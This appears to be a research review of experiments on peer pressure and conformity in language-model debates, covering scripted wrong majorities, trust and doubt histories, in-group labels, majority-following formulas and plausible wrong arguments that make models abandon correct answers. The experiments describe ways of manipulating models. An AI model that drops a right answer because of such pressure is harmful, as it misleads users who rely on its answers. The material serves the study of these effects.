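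Averaged over the four models, unanimous wrong peers raised the share of right answers that models abandoned from 15.6% to 62.9% (47 points). Unanimous right peers raised the share of wrong answers that models corrected from 32.7% to 51.5% (19 points). In a regression that allows for differences between models and tasks, wrong peers multiplied the odds of abandoning a right answer by 28.5, and right peers multiplied the odds of correcting a wrong one by 5.2. Based on these odds ratios, Qu and colleagues describe the misleading effect as five times larger.

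The averages conceal four very different models.

| Model | Right answers abandoned: mixed peers, then all wrong | Wrong answers corrected: mixed peers, then all right |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1%, then 95.5% | 55.6%, then 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8%, then 79.6% | 44.0%, then 59.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7%, then 61.3% | 24.4%, then 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5%, then 18.4% | 3.2%, then 5.0% |

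Qwen2.5-7B followed unanimous peers almost every time, whether they were right or wrong, and if anything slightly more often when they were right. It still adds heavily to the reported asymmetry because its harmful flips rose by 91 percentage points and its beneficial flips by 43. But beneficial flips started at 55.6%, so they could have risen by at most 44 points.

That high starting point comes from the baseline. With mixed peers, the right answer has three votes and each wrong answer has one, so the right answer leads by two. Switching to six wrong peers turns this lead into a deficit of six, a swing of eight votes, while switching to six right peers widens it to six, a swing of four. The experiment therefore applies twice as large a change to the models that began right and then compares how far each group moved. A model that responded only to the number of votes, and gave no special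 weight to wrong answers, could easily appear easier to mislead than to correct. The odds ratios don't remove this problem, because they use the same baseline.

Mistral-7B shows the opposite pattern even on the measure that Qu and colleagues prefer, with harmful flips rising by about 10 points and beneficial flips by about 16. It also abandoned more than half of its right answers with mixed peers, when the right answer had more support than any other.

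Comparing only the unanimous conditions, without the baseline, narrows the average gap to 11 points (62.9% against 51.5%). Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B yield to unanimous wrong peers more often than to unanimous right ones, by 13 to 21 points. But the harmful rate uses questions that the model first got right, while the beneficial rate uses questions that it first got wrong, which Qu and colleagues acknowledge are probably harder. A model may have missed such a question because a false belief makes the correct option look implausible, and six bare votes might not overcome that belief.

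They also suggest that a wrong consensus may be enough on its own to make a model doubt a correct answer, while a right consensus doesn't help it solve a question it missed, because the peers give no reasons. This may be true of some models, but it doesn't fit Qwen2.5-7B, which adopted its peers' right answer 98% of the time without needing to solve anything.

A follow-up analysis by Qu and colleagues makes a fairer comparison by including only questions that the models first got wrong. When all six peers agreed on a wrong answer, the models switched to it 56.8% of the time. When all six gave the right answer, the models switched to it 52.7% of the time, which is slightly higher than 51.5%, apparently because it includes the runs with a job title. Wrong peers were therefore about as persuasive as right ones, or somewhat more so. The 56.8% figure is probably too low, because the randomly drawn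 wrong answer was sometimes the one the model had already given, so the model could not switch to it. On a question with five options, that would happen a quarter of the time.

Instability also seems to affect these results. When six peers all gave the right answer, 19.9% of the initially wrong answers changed to a different wrong option that no peer had proposed. Gemma-2-9B changed 13.2% of its answers when its peers' answers were mixed and 30.6% when they were all right, but in the second case only 5.0% of its wrong answers became right. At least five out of six of its changes in that case must therefore have ended on a wrong answer. Conformity can't explain those changes, so either the model is unstable in this format or something went wrong in how it gave its answers or how the researchers' software read them.

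The evidence supports a narrower claim than the paper's title. Small models from 2024 often abandon right answers when six peers unanimously give the same wrong one, and for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, harmful yielding exceeds correction under both ways of counting. The factor of five depends largely on the mixed baseline. The GPT-4o results point the other way when a correct peer is available, but that experiment used a different model and live peers that were often divided, while the scripted peers were unanimous. Neither experiment settles whether models in general are easier to mislead than to correct.

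### What a sound test needs

Separating peer influence from instability first requires a second answer from the same model, in the same format and starting from the same first answer, but without any peers. The closest condition in the experiment by Qu and colleagues has all six peers say they are unsure. In that condition 25.3% of answers changed, less than with committed peers, so the extra text alone doesn't account for the effect of unanimous peers. But unsure peers are still a social signal. The models' stated confidence fell by 2.9 points on a ten-point scale, and Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer more often with unsure peers (44.0%) than with mixed ones (39.5%). Qu and colleagues also don't divide the 25.3% into harmful and beneficial flips, so readers can't compare either kind with its own baseline.

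A longer debate needs a control that runs for as many rounds. Batra and colleagues ran three copies of a model for the same number of rounds with and without the others' responses in the prompt, using Llama-3.1-8B and the newer Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-E4B. After twelve rounds without communication, about 36% of the groups that started out divided had become unanimous, which an observer would probably have mistaken for persuasion.

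The no-peer answer isn't a neutral reference either, because reconsidering can itself make answers worse. In the same experiments, reconsidering alone lowered the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B, so debate looked considerably better compared with reconsidering alone than with a vote on the first answers. Studies should therefore report both comparisons. The control should also show the agent as much of its own earlier work as the debate prompt does, because a model that can reread its reasoning may well change its answer less often. Hao and colleagues show only the earlier answer, while Batra and colleagues include the full earlier response. Running the control more than once would show how many of the agents that pass it the first time later change their answers by chance.

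The peers must also be right in some trials and wrong in others, with equal support in both, so that a model can't score well by never changing its answer or by always copying. A scripted experiment can do this by showing each model unanimous right peers and unanimous wrong peers on every question, whatever it answered first. Three of the resulting combinations are familiar: a right answer against wrong peers, a wrong answer against right peers, and a wrong answer against peers who agree on a different wrong one. The fourth, a right answer with peers who support it, is a useful check because any right answer that a model abandons there is a sign of instability. Qu and colleagues ran this combination, but they calculated harmful flips only for mixed and unanimously wrong peers.

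Researchers also need to state the denominator when they report flip rates. GPT-4o's 295 harmful flips are 31% of its conforming flips, 20% of the correct answers that were stable when it answered alone, and 6% of all pairs in the experiment.

Five agents that answer the same question see largely the same set of answers, so 5,200 pairs from 1,040 questions carry less information than 5,200 independent trials would. Batra and colleagues allow for this by resampling whole questions when they calculate margins of error. Qu and colleagues account for repeated use of a question in their regressions, but they note that with around 100,000 rows of data, nearly any difference will be statistically significant. With that much data, the size of an effect is much more informative than its p-value.

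Even with the right denominator, the choice of questions can change a rate severalfold. Hao and colleagues also collected 14,055 cases where GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had both answered correctly, and showed each model three scripted peers who agreed on a wrong answer and one who gave the right one. GPT-4o abandoned its answer in 5.1% of these cases and Qwen3-Plus in 2.9%. On the questions where its own copies had disagreed, GPT-4o abandoned 20.1% of its stable right answers. The peer pressure also differed, since the live peers on those questions were split in various ways. But the larger set covers 3,049 questions, and the copies had not disagreed on at least 2,000 of them. GPT-4o probably knew the answers to many of those.

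## The number and identity of opposing peers

In Hao and colleagues' main experiment, the GPT-4o agents that followed their peers had seen only a list of the options their peers chose. Such a list shows how many peers chose each option and, if the prompt names them, who they are. The calculation for a four-option question implies that a model should yield more when more independent peers disagree with it, and less to peers that resemble it. In experiments with scripted peers, models do give more weight to larger majorities, but many also give more weight to peers that resemble them.

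### Adding correct peers one at a time

*LLMs Trust Their Own* tests 12 open-weight models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, released in 2024 and early 2025, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. Each model first answers the questions alone and is retested only on those it got right. In the retest, a new prompt shows the letters that seven scripted participants chose, followed by the question, but leaves out the model's own earlier answer. A trial counts as conformity only if the model picks the same wrong letter as the majority.

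When all seven participants were wrong, the models conformed in 13.3% of trials on average. Llama-3.2-3B conformed in 40.8%, and no other model exceeded 16.9%. The experimenters then replaced the wrong participants with correct ones, called allies, one at a time.

| Wrong peers against correct peers | 3–4 billion parameters | 7–14 billion | 27–72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 against 0 | 27.8% | 10.4% | 7.1% |
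| 6 against 1 | 29.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| 5 against 2 | 25.2% | 11.5% | 4.3% |
| 4 against 3 | 15.2% | 6.0% | 1.3% |
| 3 against 4 | 3.5% | 2.9% | 0.3% |

The large models conformed less with each additional ally. The smaller models hardly changed until the two sides were almost equal in number, and mostly stopped conforming once the wrong answer was in the minority. In Asch's experiments, a single ally cut human conformity from about 32% to 5.5%, but it had no clear effect on the average across the 12 models (13.3% against 14.1%).

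*LLMs Trust Their Own* treats this as a weakness, since an ally protects people but not models. But someone who simply counted votes would also care little about one ally, because six votes against one is still a lead of five. Conformity probably fell steeply among Asch's participants more because they were no longer alone than because the ally gave them evidence about the lines. The small and medium models behave roughly like vote counters, which is a problem mainly because they had answered these questions correctly without seeing any votes.

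Five of the 12 models conformed more with one ally than with none, which vote counting can't explain. All five had 14 billion parameters or fewer, and conformity in one of them, Qwen2.5-7B, rose by 9.6 percentage points. Perhaps seven identical answers look like an artificial test and six against one looks like a real vote, but nobody has tested this.

Conformity also depends on how well a model knows the material. Within each model, it was highest on the tasks that were hardest for the other eleven models. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had found something similar across the 57 subjects of MMLU. According to the summary in *LLMs Trust Their Own*, conformity rose as accuracy in a subject fell (a correlation of −0.78) and as the model's initial confidence fell. Under Bayes' rule, a model should give way more readily when it is unsure. But a correlation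 across subjects can't show that the models do it for that reason, since hard subjects also produce more lucky first guesses and more tempting wrong options.

The same dependence on knowledge probably explains much of the effect of model size. Larger models solved far more of the questions alone (the rank correlation between size and accuracy was 0.95). The direct link between size and conformity was weaker and, with only 12 models, not statistically significant.

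### A formula for following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia have tried to describe with one number how strongly a majority influences a model. They tested ten models from the GPT, Claude and Llama families, all from 2024 or earlier. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024) sets out the method, and a later version appeared in *Science Advances* in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

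Each simulation starts with $N$ agents, half of which hold opinion "k" and half "z". At each step the program picks one agent at random and sends the model a list of all the other agents, each with a random name and the letter it supports. The program describes these agents as friends and asks which opinion the model wants to support. The prompt leaves out the agent's own current opinion and everything from earlier steps. The program swaps the two letters at random because most models slightly prefer one.

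Let $N_+$ and $N_-$ be the numbers of agents that hold each opinion. The average opinion is

$$m = \frac{N_+ - N_-}{N},$$

which is 0 for an even split and 1 if everyone holds the first opinion. De Marzo and colleagues found that the probability of choosing the first opinion roughly follows

$$P(m) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right].$$

Here $\tanh$ is the hyperbolic tangent, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and $\beta$ is the majority force, which the researchers fit separately for each model and group size. At $\beta = 0$, the model ignores the others and picks at random. At $\beta = 1$, when the group is nearly evenly divided, it behaves much as if it copied one randomly chosen agent. At higher values, it picks the option with a small lead more often than that option's share of the group.

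| Majority force $\beta$ | Chance of joining a 60% majority | 75% majority | 90% majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 55% | 62% | 69% |
| 1 | 60% | 73% | 83% |
| 2 | 69% | 88% | 96% |
| 3.5 | 80% | 97% | 99.6% |

The formula has the same form as a standard model of magnets, in which each atom tends to align with the average of the rest, so the researchers could use that model's mathematics. After many updates, the average opinion $m$ drifts at a rate of $\tanh(\beta m) - m$. When $m$ is small, this is about $(\beta - 1)m$, so a small lead grows if $\beta$ is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1.

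A force above 1 gives one opinion a stable lead, but full agreement takes more. When the force is fairly strong, a share of about $e^{-2\beta}$ of the agents hold the minority opinion at any moment. In a group of $N$ that makes $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters, which falls to one when

$$\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln N.$$

Above this value, the last dissent soon disappears by chance. Below it, unanimity requires a rare coincidence, and the expected time to reach it grows exponentially with group size.

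For most models, the majority force fell as groups grew, so each has a critical size beyond which its agents stop reaching consensus. De Marzo and colleagues estimated this size at about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. By the formula, the majority force at those sizes is about 1.7, 2.2 and 3.5. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group tested. In one run, 150 Llama 3 70B agents failed to agree. When the researchers separated the two camps and let each start again, the groups kept splitting until they were small enough to agree.

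The earlier version of the paper reports exceptions to De Marzo's claim that all the models followed the same law, quoted in AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus*, a press release from the University of Konstanz. The curve fits poorly for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities, and two of five rewordings of the prompt gave Llama 3 70B a very different curve. When the opinions were named "yes" and "no", the preference for "yes" was so strong that the formula no longer fit.

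Researchers disagree about why the force falls with group size. De Marzo and colleagues asked the same models to find the more frequent letter in a sequence, and accuracy hardly depended on length. GPT-3.5 Turbo was right on 84% of nearly balanced lists of 51 letters and 80% of lists of 501, although it doesn't follow majorities even in groups of 20. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that the decline comes from the social wording of the prompt. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) measured the curve again and attributes the decline to models reading weak majorities less accurately as the list gets longer. Both explanations may be partly right, because a list of named friends could be harder to read than a string of letters.

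*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* also reports that the models always joined a 75% majority, regardless of group size. This fits badly with a single curve, which at a force near 1 would have them join about 73% of the time. The paper defines the critical size as the point where the force drops to 1, a lower threshold than $\tfrac{1}{2}\ln N$, so its critical sizes aren't directly comparable with those of De Marzo and colleagues.

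Bayes' rule gives a curve of the same shape. Suppose a question has two possible answers and each of $N$ independent peers is right with probability $r$. A model with no view of its own should then choose the first answer with confidence

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right], \quad \text{where } \beta = \frac{N}{2}\ln\frac{r}{1-r}.$$

If a model weighed votes as evidence, its majority force would rise in proportion to group size. With peers who are right 60% of the time, an 11–9 split makes the leading answer 69% likely and a 55–45 split makes it 98% likely, though the average opinion is 0.1 in both cases. The measured force instead falls as the group grows. If peers share errors, the force should rise more slowly, but that gives no obvious reason for it to fall.

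This comparison has to stay hypothetical because the choice between "k" and "z" has no right answer; only the letter-counting test had one. The simulations therefore can't produce a harmful flip or show whether a model would resist a majority it had reason to think was wrong. ScienceAlert's *1000 AI agents started agreeing without anyone telling them to* notes that the agents also had no memory, reward or unequal information. For multi-agent debate, the most useful finding is that the stronger models reached unanimity in groups far larger than the usual three to seven agents, based only on each other's choices. If copies of such a model agree at the end of a debate, their agreement alone is weak evidence that any of them knew the answer.

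*Conformity and social impact on AI agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) has since tested visual questions that have right answers. According to *LLMs Trust Their Own*, even a small fraction of correct answers among the peers reduced conformity, and an even split nearly eliminated it. Larger models conformed less on simple tasks but were as vulnerable as small ones on tasks at the limit of their ability.

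### Peers with a track record

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) gave models some information about how often their peers had been right before. Their benchmark, BenchForm, has 3,299 multiple-choice questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems that language models used to find difficult. Six scripted peers each name an option in a short sentence without giving a reason, and the tested model answers last.

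The test by Weng and colleagues has five versions, which they call protocols. In the Raw protocol, the model answers alone. In Correct Guidance, all six peers give the right answer, and in Wrong Guidance, all six give the same wrong answer. The Trust protocol adds five earlier questions that the peers answered correctly before answering the current one incorrectly. In the Doubt protocol, the peers answer the earlier questions incorrectly and the current one correctly. The model is not told which earlier answers were correct, so it can notice a good or bad record only if it can judge those questions itself.

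The table shows the share of questions that each model answered correctly alone and then answered wrongly under each protocol.

| Model | Peers wrong, no history | Trust: peers wrong after being right | Doubt: peers right after being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Llama3.1-70B | 9.2% | 15.6% | 73.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 35.3% | 31.5% | 91.2% |
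| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Llama3-8B | 61.1% | 54.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2-7B | 95.3% | 79.4% | 27.5% |
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |

Five of these nine models were more likely to follow their peers into a wrong answer when those peers had been right before. Llama3-70B abandoned three times as many right answers under pressure from previously reliable peers as from strangers. Giving more weight to peers with a good record is a sensible response to the evidence. The other four models went wrong less often in the Trust protocol, and three of them are the smallest in the table. They may have been unable to tell that the earlier answers were correct.

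Weng and colleagues call all three columns conformity rates, which is misleading for Doubt. In Doubt, the peers give the right answer on the last question, so a model that abandons its own right answer is moving away from the group. Weng and colleagues conclude that models learn to doubt more readily than to trust. The model may instead be imitating the pattern in its prompt, since the Doubt history consists of five questions with six wrong answers each. A control with the same history and no peers on the last question would help separate distrust from imitation.

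BenchForm also has no run in which the model reconsiders alone, so all the rates include some answers that would have changed anyway.

Correct Guidance measures how readily a model accepts right answers from its peers. Of the nine models, Llama3.1-70B was best at resisting unfamiliar peers who gave wrong answers, but it corrected only 12.0% of its mistakes when six peers gave the right answer. Qwen2-7B corrected 98.7% but followed wrong peers almost as often. On this evidence, Qwen2-72B did better than either, correcting 56.1% of its mistakes and abandoning 28.9% of its right answers when peers were wrong.

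Weng and colleagues also varied how many earlier questions the peers had answered and how many peers agreed. Llama3-70B's conformity rate in the Trust protocol rose from 33.9% after one earlier question to 44.4% after five. The number of agreeing peers had a larger effect, as cutting the majority from six to three lowered the model's rate in the Doubt protocol from 69.9% to 32.6%. Much of that drop occurred when the first peer dissented.

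Qwen2-72B did the opposite in the Trust protocol. When one of the six peers dissented and gave the right answer, the model's conformity rate rose from about 30% to 39.9%. Weng and colleagues suggest that a lone dissenter can strengthen conformity, and the result resembles the rise that one ally caused in Qwen2.5-7B. But their dissenter had a bad record, because they kept the prompts the same length by having it give wrong answers on the earlier questions and then switch to the right one. A model that weighed the peers' records would side with the five reliable peers over the unreliable one.

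### Peers from the model's own family

A prompt can also label each peer by type. In one condition of *LLMs Trust Their Own*, the model reads that it is, for example, a Qwen language model, and that some of the other participants are also Qwen models while the rest are GPT models. Each of the seven wrong answers is labeled with one of the two model families. The peers are still scripted, so only the label differs.

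The average model conformed in 16.4% of trials when its peers were labeled as members of its own family, compared with 13.3% when they had no labels. Ten of the 12 models conformed more with the family labels, but the increase isn't statistically significant ($p = 0.086$). It becomes significant when Llama-3.2-3B, which conformed by far the most without labels, is excluded. This is weak evidence, because the outlier was removed after the results were known. Labeling the peers as GPT had a clearer effect and cut conformity to 6.9%. The 9.5-point difference between the two labels is well outside the margin of error.

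The independence of peers would be a reason to do the opposite, since models from one family probably make similar mistakes. The experiment also gives reasons to doubt that models trust relatives because they know what those relatives can do. When the prompt divided the participants into Group Blue and Group Green, which are meaningless labels, conformity was 16.4% with the model's own group and 4.2% with the other. These labels had a larger effect than a real difference between families.

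An ally's effect also depended on the peers' labels. Conformity rose to 21.6% when six peers from the model's own family were wrong and one labelled as a GPT model was right, and fell to 3.2% when six GPT peers were wrong and one from the model's own family was right. In a mixed group, a model from outside a family is the most likely to notice that family's shared mistake, but its correction may push these models further toward the mistake. Describing the wrong peers as safety-certified also raised conformity from 13.3% to 19.6%, and describing them as uncertified lowered it to 6.2%, although the prompt gave no evidence for either description.

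Chain of thought, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering, cut conformity to unlabelled peers from 13.3% to 6.7%, and from 7.1% to 2.6% among models with 27 billion parameters or more. All these figures come from tests with a wrong majority, so they don't measure whether the models also became less willing to accept a correct one.

In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, models using reasoning still conformed significantly more to peers from their own family (8.1%) than to GPT peers (4.7%, $p = 0.0017$). The paper nevertheless concludes that reasoning largely removes the effects of group labels, because neither kind of label then differs significantly from no label on average. Reasoning did shrink the gap between the two kinds from 9.5 points to 3.3, partly because it reduced conformity overall. The analysis also makes dozens of comparisons without correcting for their number, so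 the smaller label effects need to be replicated before anyone relies on them.

Chain of thought also changed the effect of allies. The smallest models' conformity declined gradually, from 14.3% with no allies to 9.9% with four, instead of dropping abruptly once the wrong peers were outnumbered. The rate with four allies was higher than the 3.5% measured without reasoning, possibly because a small model's own reasoning sometimes leads it to the same wrong answer that the remaining peers support.

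### Removing the names

In an ordinary debate, the prompt tells the agent which of the earlier answers is its own. In *Measuring and Mitigating Identity Bias in Multi-Agent Debate via Anonymization*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ask how much this distinction matters. They treat a debating agent as if it kept a score for every possible answer. Each score starts at a level that reflects the model's beliefs and rises each time that answer appears in the prompt, by one amount if the agent gave it and another if a peer did. The agent gives each answer with a probability proportional to its score.

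Suppose an agent and one peer disagree. Let $a_s$ and $a_p$ be the starting scores of the agent's own answer and the peer's answer, $w_s$ and $w_p$ the weights for self and peer, and $S$ the sum of all the scores after the update. Then

$$P(\text{follow peer}) - P(\text{keep own}) = \frac{(a_p - a_s) + (w_p - w_s)}{S}.$$

The first bracket is about the answers, and the second is about who gave them. If the prompt removes the labels, the agent can't tell which of the two answers is its own, so the weights should be equal and the second bracket disappears. Choi, Zhu and Li measure the difference between following the peer and keeping one's own answer, with and without labels, and attribute the change to identity. They find that identity affects many models, and much more often pushes an agent toward its peer than toward its own earlier answer.

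Weighting all answers equally follows the equal weight view, and it suits copies of one model, which have the same average accuracy. In a group of unequal models it may do harm, because a strong model can't favour its own answer if it doesn't know which one that is. Anonymity also doesn't hide how many answers agree, so an agent that reads five unlabelled answers, four of them the same, still faces a majority of four.

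## Peers' reasons, wrong arguments and stated confidence

In most of the tests with majorities and labels, peers name an option without giving a reason. In a debate, peers with wrong answers also send their reasoning, which a model may find convincing.

### What a wrong argument adds to a wrong answer

Hao and colleagues kept a peer's wrong answer fixed and varied the text that accompanied it. In each of 500 cases, the prompt gave GPT-4o a question, listed the correct option as GPT-4o's earlier answer, and added a message from one scripted peer who preferred a wrong option. GPT-4o then answered again. The shortest message contained only the peer's option. Other versions added an assertion that the option was correct, text that resembled reasoning but didn't address the question, or a plausible but wrong argument about the question.

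A typical piece of irrelevant text describes the option as a good fit for the overall context, with no clear reason to exclude it. The plausible arguments are much better. One contains the false claim that the standard version of GARCH, a statistical model of how price volatility changes over time, captures leverage effects, in which volatility rises more after a fall in price than after an equal gain. The argument also mentions that the model uses squared price changes, which are the same for a fall and an equal gain, so a careful reader could find the mistake without outside help.

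The researchers then gave the same cases and messages to DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer only | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| Assertion that the answer is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| Irrelevant text | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| Plausible wrong argument | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

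A bare assertion made no difference to GPT-4o, but irrelevant text raised its rate of adopting the wrong answer by 13 points, perhaps because the appearance of reasoning was enough to sway it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash yielded less to irrelevant text than to a bare answer. One guess is that it took the empty reasoning as a sign that the peer had nothing better to offer. Qwen3-Plus responded to the assertion, but irrelevant text had no further effect. All three models adopted the wrong answer most often when it came with a plausible argument.

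The effect of irrelevant text on GPT-4o is less certain than it appears from the table. In another run with 500 cases and different messages, irrelevant text added only 2 points to the rate for a bare answer, while the plausible argument added another 12. The irrelevant text is also about 130 tokens (word pieces) longer than the assertion, and the plausible argument is about 100 tokens longer than the irrelevant text, so some of the increase may come from length alone.

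None of these rates describe ordinary debate. Hao and colleagues chose the cases from questions on which GPT-4o agents appeared to have dropped a right answer after reading their peers' reasoning. The earlier answer in the prompt also matched GPT-4o's real first answer in only 253 of the 500 cases. In 193 of the others, GPT-4o's real first answer was the option that the scripted peer then proposed, so when GPT-4o "adopted" the peer's answer, it was returning to its own. This probably helps to explain why a bare answer worked 64% of the time. On the broader set of questions that both had first answered correctly, GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus gave up their answers far less often, even to a wrong majority. The lower rates for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen3-Plus in the table may also partly reflect the selection of questions, which targeted GPT-4o's weaknesses.

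Selecting cases in which a model kept its answer once can also overstate how firmly it holds that answer. Hao and colleagues selected 145 cases in which GPT-4o had kept its assigned right answer when shown a wrong one without reasons. When they retested these cases with new calls and somewhat different prompts, GPT-4o adopted the wrong answer, again given without reasons, in 45.5% of them.

The five-agent debates are a better guide to the effect of reasons that peers write in good faith. Of the 487 agents that changed their answers only after reading their peers' reasoning, 146 corrected a wrong answer, 166 gave up a right one, and 175 switched between wrong ones. When Hao and colleagues compared agents with equal numbers of peers on their side, adding reasons raised the share of right answers that agents abandoned for a peer's from about 24% to 32%. The share of wrong answers that agents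 corrected, when at least one peer was right, rose from 33% to 40%. Reasons therefore made GPT-4o more likely to change both right and wrong answers, but did not clearly improve its ability to tell good arguments from bad ones.

Seeing peers' reasoning had the most effect on agents that no peer agreed with. When an agent had the right answer and all four of its peers disagreed with it, it switched to a wrong answer in 68% of cases if it saw only their answers, and in 96% if it also saw their reasoning. When three of the four peers agreed with it, the rate was about 6% either way.

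### Wrong arguments written to order

In *Who Flips?* (June 2026), Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues tested how newer models respond to a wrong argument alone. They had a model write an argument for each wrong option of an MMLU question, in one, three, five or ten sentences. In a new session, the model answered the question without help. If it was right, they showed it one of the arguments, introduced only as reasoning that supports another choice, and asked again. They used 2,052 questions and seven models, with reasoning modes switched off.

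In half of the tests, the prompt added that the model itself had produced the argument in an earlier session when asked the same question.

| Model | Refused to write the argument | Flipped by an anonymous argument | Flipped when told the argument was its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.3% | 97.3% | 97.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.1% | 75.8% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 11.0% | 64.3% | 83.0% |
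| Qwen3.5-9B | 5.3% | 39.3% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.1% | 23.4% | 30.4% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 4.6% | 23.0% | 24.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 13.1% | 17.5% | 20.3% |

Models that refused more often to write wrong arguments were not better at resisting them. Llama-3.1-8B refused far more often than any other model, but abandoned nearly all its correct answers when it read the arguments it had agreed to write. GPT-5.1 almost never refused and kept about three quarters of its answers.

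Every model flipped more often when the prompt attributed the argument to the model itself. This looks like a bias toward its own work, but the attribution is also misleading because it omits that the researchers had instructed the model to defend that option. A model that believes the attribution has evidence that it reached a different answer on another occasion, which, like disagreement from a copy of itself, is a reason to be somewhat less confident.

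Nikeghbal and colleagues did not ask the models again without an argument, so some flips may be due to instability. They also did not test arguments for the right answer, so a model with a low flip rate could be good at spotting bad arguments or merely slow to change its mind.

Flip rates varied widely by subject, from 20.9% in elementary mathematics to 80.8% in moral disputes, averaged over models, lengths and both kinds of attribution. Security studies (80.6%), professional law (74.7%) and moral scenarios (74.1%) were also near the top, while eight of the ten subjects with the lowest flip rates were in science, technology or mathematics. Nikeghbal and colleagues suggest that mathematical answers can be verified, whereas the humanities leave room for interpretation. That can't be the whole explanation, since virology (69.2%) and global facts (62.6%) also had high rates. A model can't check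 a peer's argument about a half-remembered fact by working it out again, as it can with a sum.

Flip rates were highest in the subjects where models most readily wrote arguments for wrong answers. Some questions in these subjects may have wrong answers that are easier to defend.

### The listener and the speaker

Nikeghbal and colleagues also showed each model the ten-sentence arguments that the other six had written. On average, these flipped 48.6% of answers, compared with 50.2% for the model's own arguments. Which model read the argument accounted for 76.7% of the variation in flip rates, and which model wrote it accounted for 12.0%. Llama-3.1-8B was swayed by nearly all the other models, and Qwen3.5-35B by hardly any.

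In this experiment, the models that were good at persuading others usually kept their own answers. GPT-5.1, Gemma-4-26B and Qwen3.5-35B changed at most about 18% of their answers in response to other models' arguments, and their own arguments flipped others at least 57% of the time. Llama-3.1-8B changed 99% of its answers and flipped others only 24% of the time.

Part of this gap arises because each model's persuasion score excludes its effect on itself. Llama-3.1-8B is the easiest model to persuade, so its own score leaves out the easiest target, and the steady models' scores each leave out a hard one. If all seven models wrote equally persuasive arguments, the published flip rates would still give Llama-3.1-8B a score of about 40% and the three steady models about 54%. That accounts for 14 points of a gap of at least 33. The rest probably comes from differences in how well the models argue.

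For each question, the researchers then collected the argument that had flipped the most models. These arguments flipped 61.5% of answers on average, up from 50.2%. Some increase was bound to appear because the researchers chose arguments that had already worked on the same models. GPT-5.1's flip rate rose by only 2.4 points, within the margin of error, even though other models had supplied most of the arguments.

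In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models* (2026), Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues measured persuasion between pairs of models in finer detail. Seven open-weight models, from Gemma-3-4B to Qwen2.5-72B, labelled texts as positive or negative, answers to common-sense questions as yes or no, and remarks as literal or sarcastic. Each model labelled every item ten times and explained its labels. When two models disagreed, one of them, the listener, saw its own label and explanation alongside the peer's, then labelled the item ten more times.

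The influence score is based on the shift in the listener's probability of giving the peer's label $y$:

$$\Delta = P(y \text{ after reading the peer}) - P(y \text{ alone}).$$

If a listener calls a remark sarcastic in all ten tries, then reads a peer who calls it literal and agrees with that peer in seven of the next ten, the shift is 0.7. Laustsen and colleagues averaged these shifts over items and rescaled some cases so that the maximum is always 1. They recorded negative shifts, in which a listener moves further from its peer, separately as backfiring. Backfiring occurred in about 15% of interactions on sarcasm, 12% on common sense and 7% on sentiment.

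Most pairs of large models scored above 0.5, so peers were very influential. Almost no labels changed when the peer agreed with the listener, which suggests that models did not change their labels just because they were asked again. As in *Who Flips?*, the listener mattered more than the speaker. Across models and tasks, the standard deviation of a model's average score was 0.19 as a listener and 0.10 as a speaker. These figures come from only four large models on three tasks.

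Persuasive models were not always hard to persuade. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b was both persuasive and hard to persuade, especially on sarcasm. Gemma-3-27B also persuaded others well, but it was the easiest to persuade, with scores from 0.78 to 0.89, even though its labels had hardly varied when it worked alone. Across the models and tasks, those that labelled more consistently were easier to persuade (a rank correlation of 0.61).

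That is surprising only if consistency reflects knowledge. On the sarcasm task, Gemma-3-27B gave the same label to 92% of the texts in all ten tries, although the two labels are about equally common in the data. The model was probably poor at recognizing sarcasm, so yielding to a peer may have been reasonable. The exchange improved performance most on sarcasm and generally reduced it on sentiment, the easiest task.

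Laustsen and colleagues also tested the effect of explanations, using sarcasm and mainly one pair of models. When they removed both sides' explanations and left only the labels, Qwen2.5-72B's influence over Llama-3.3-70B fell slightly, from 0.53 to 0.45, while Llama-3.3-70B's influence over Qwen2.5-72B rose from 0.13 to 0.53. Removing Qwen2.5-72B's own earlier label and explanation raised the latter further, to 0.76. Qwen2.5-72B's earlier reasoning apparently helped it resist. The agents in Hao and colleagues' study see their earlier answer without the reasoning behind it, which may make them easier to sway than agents in a debate that shows both.

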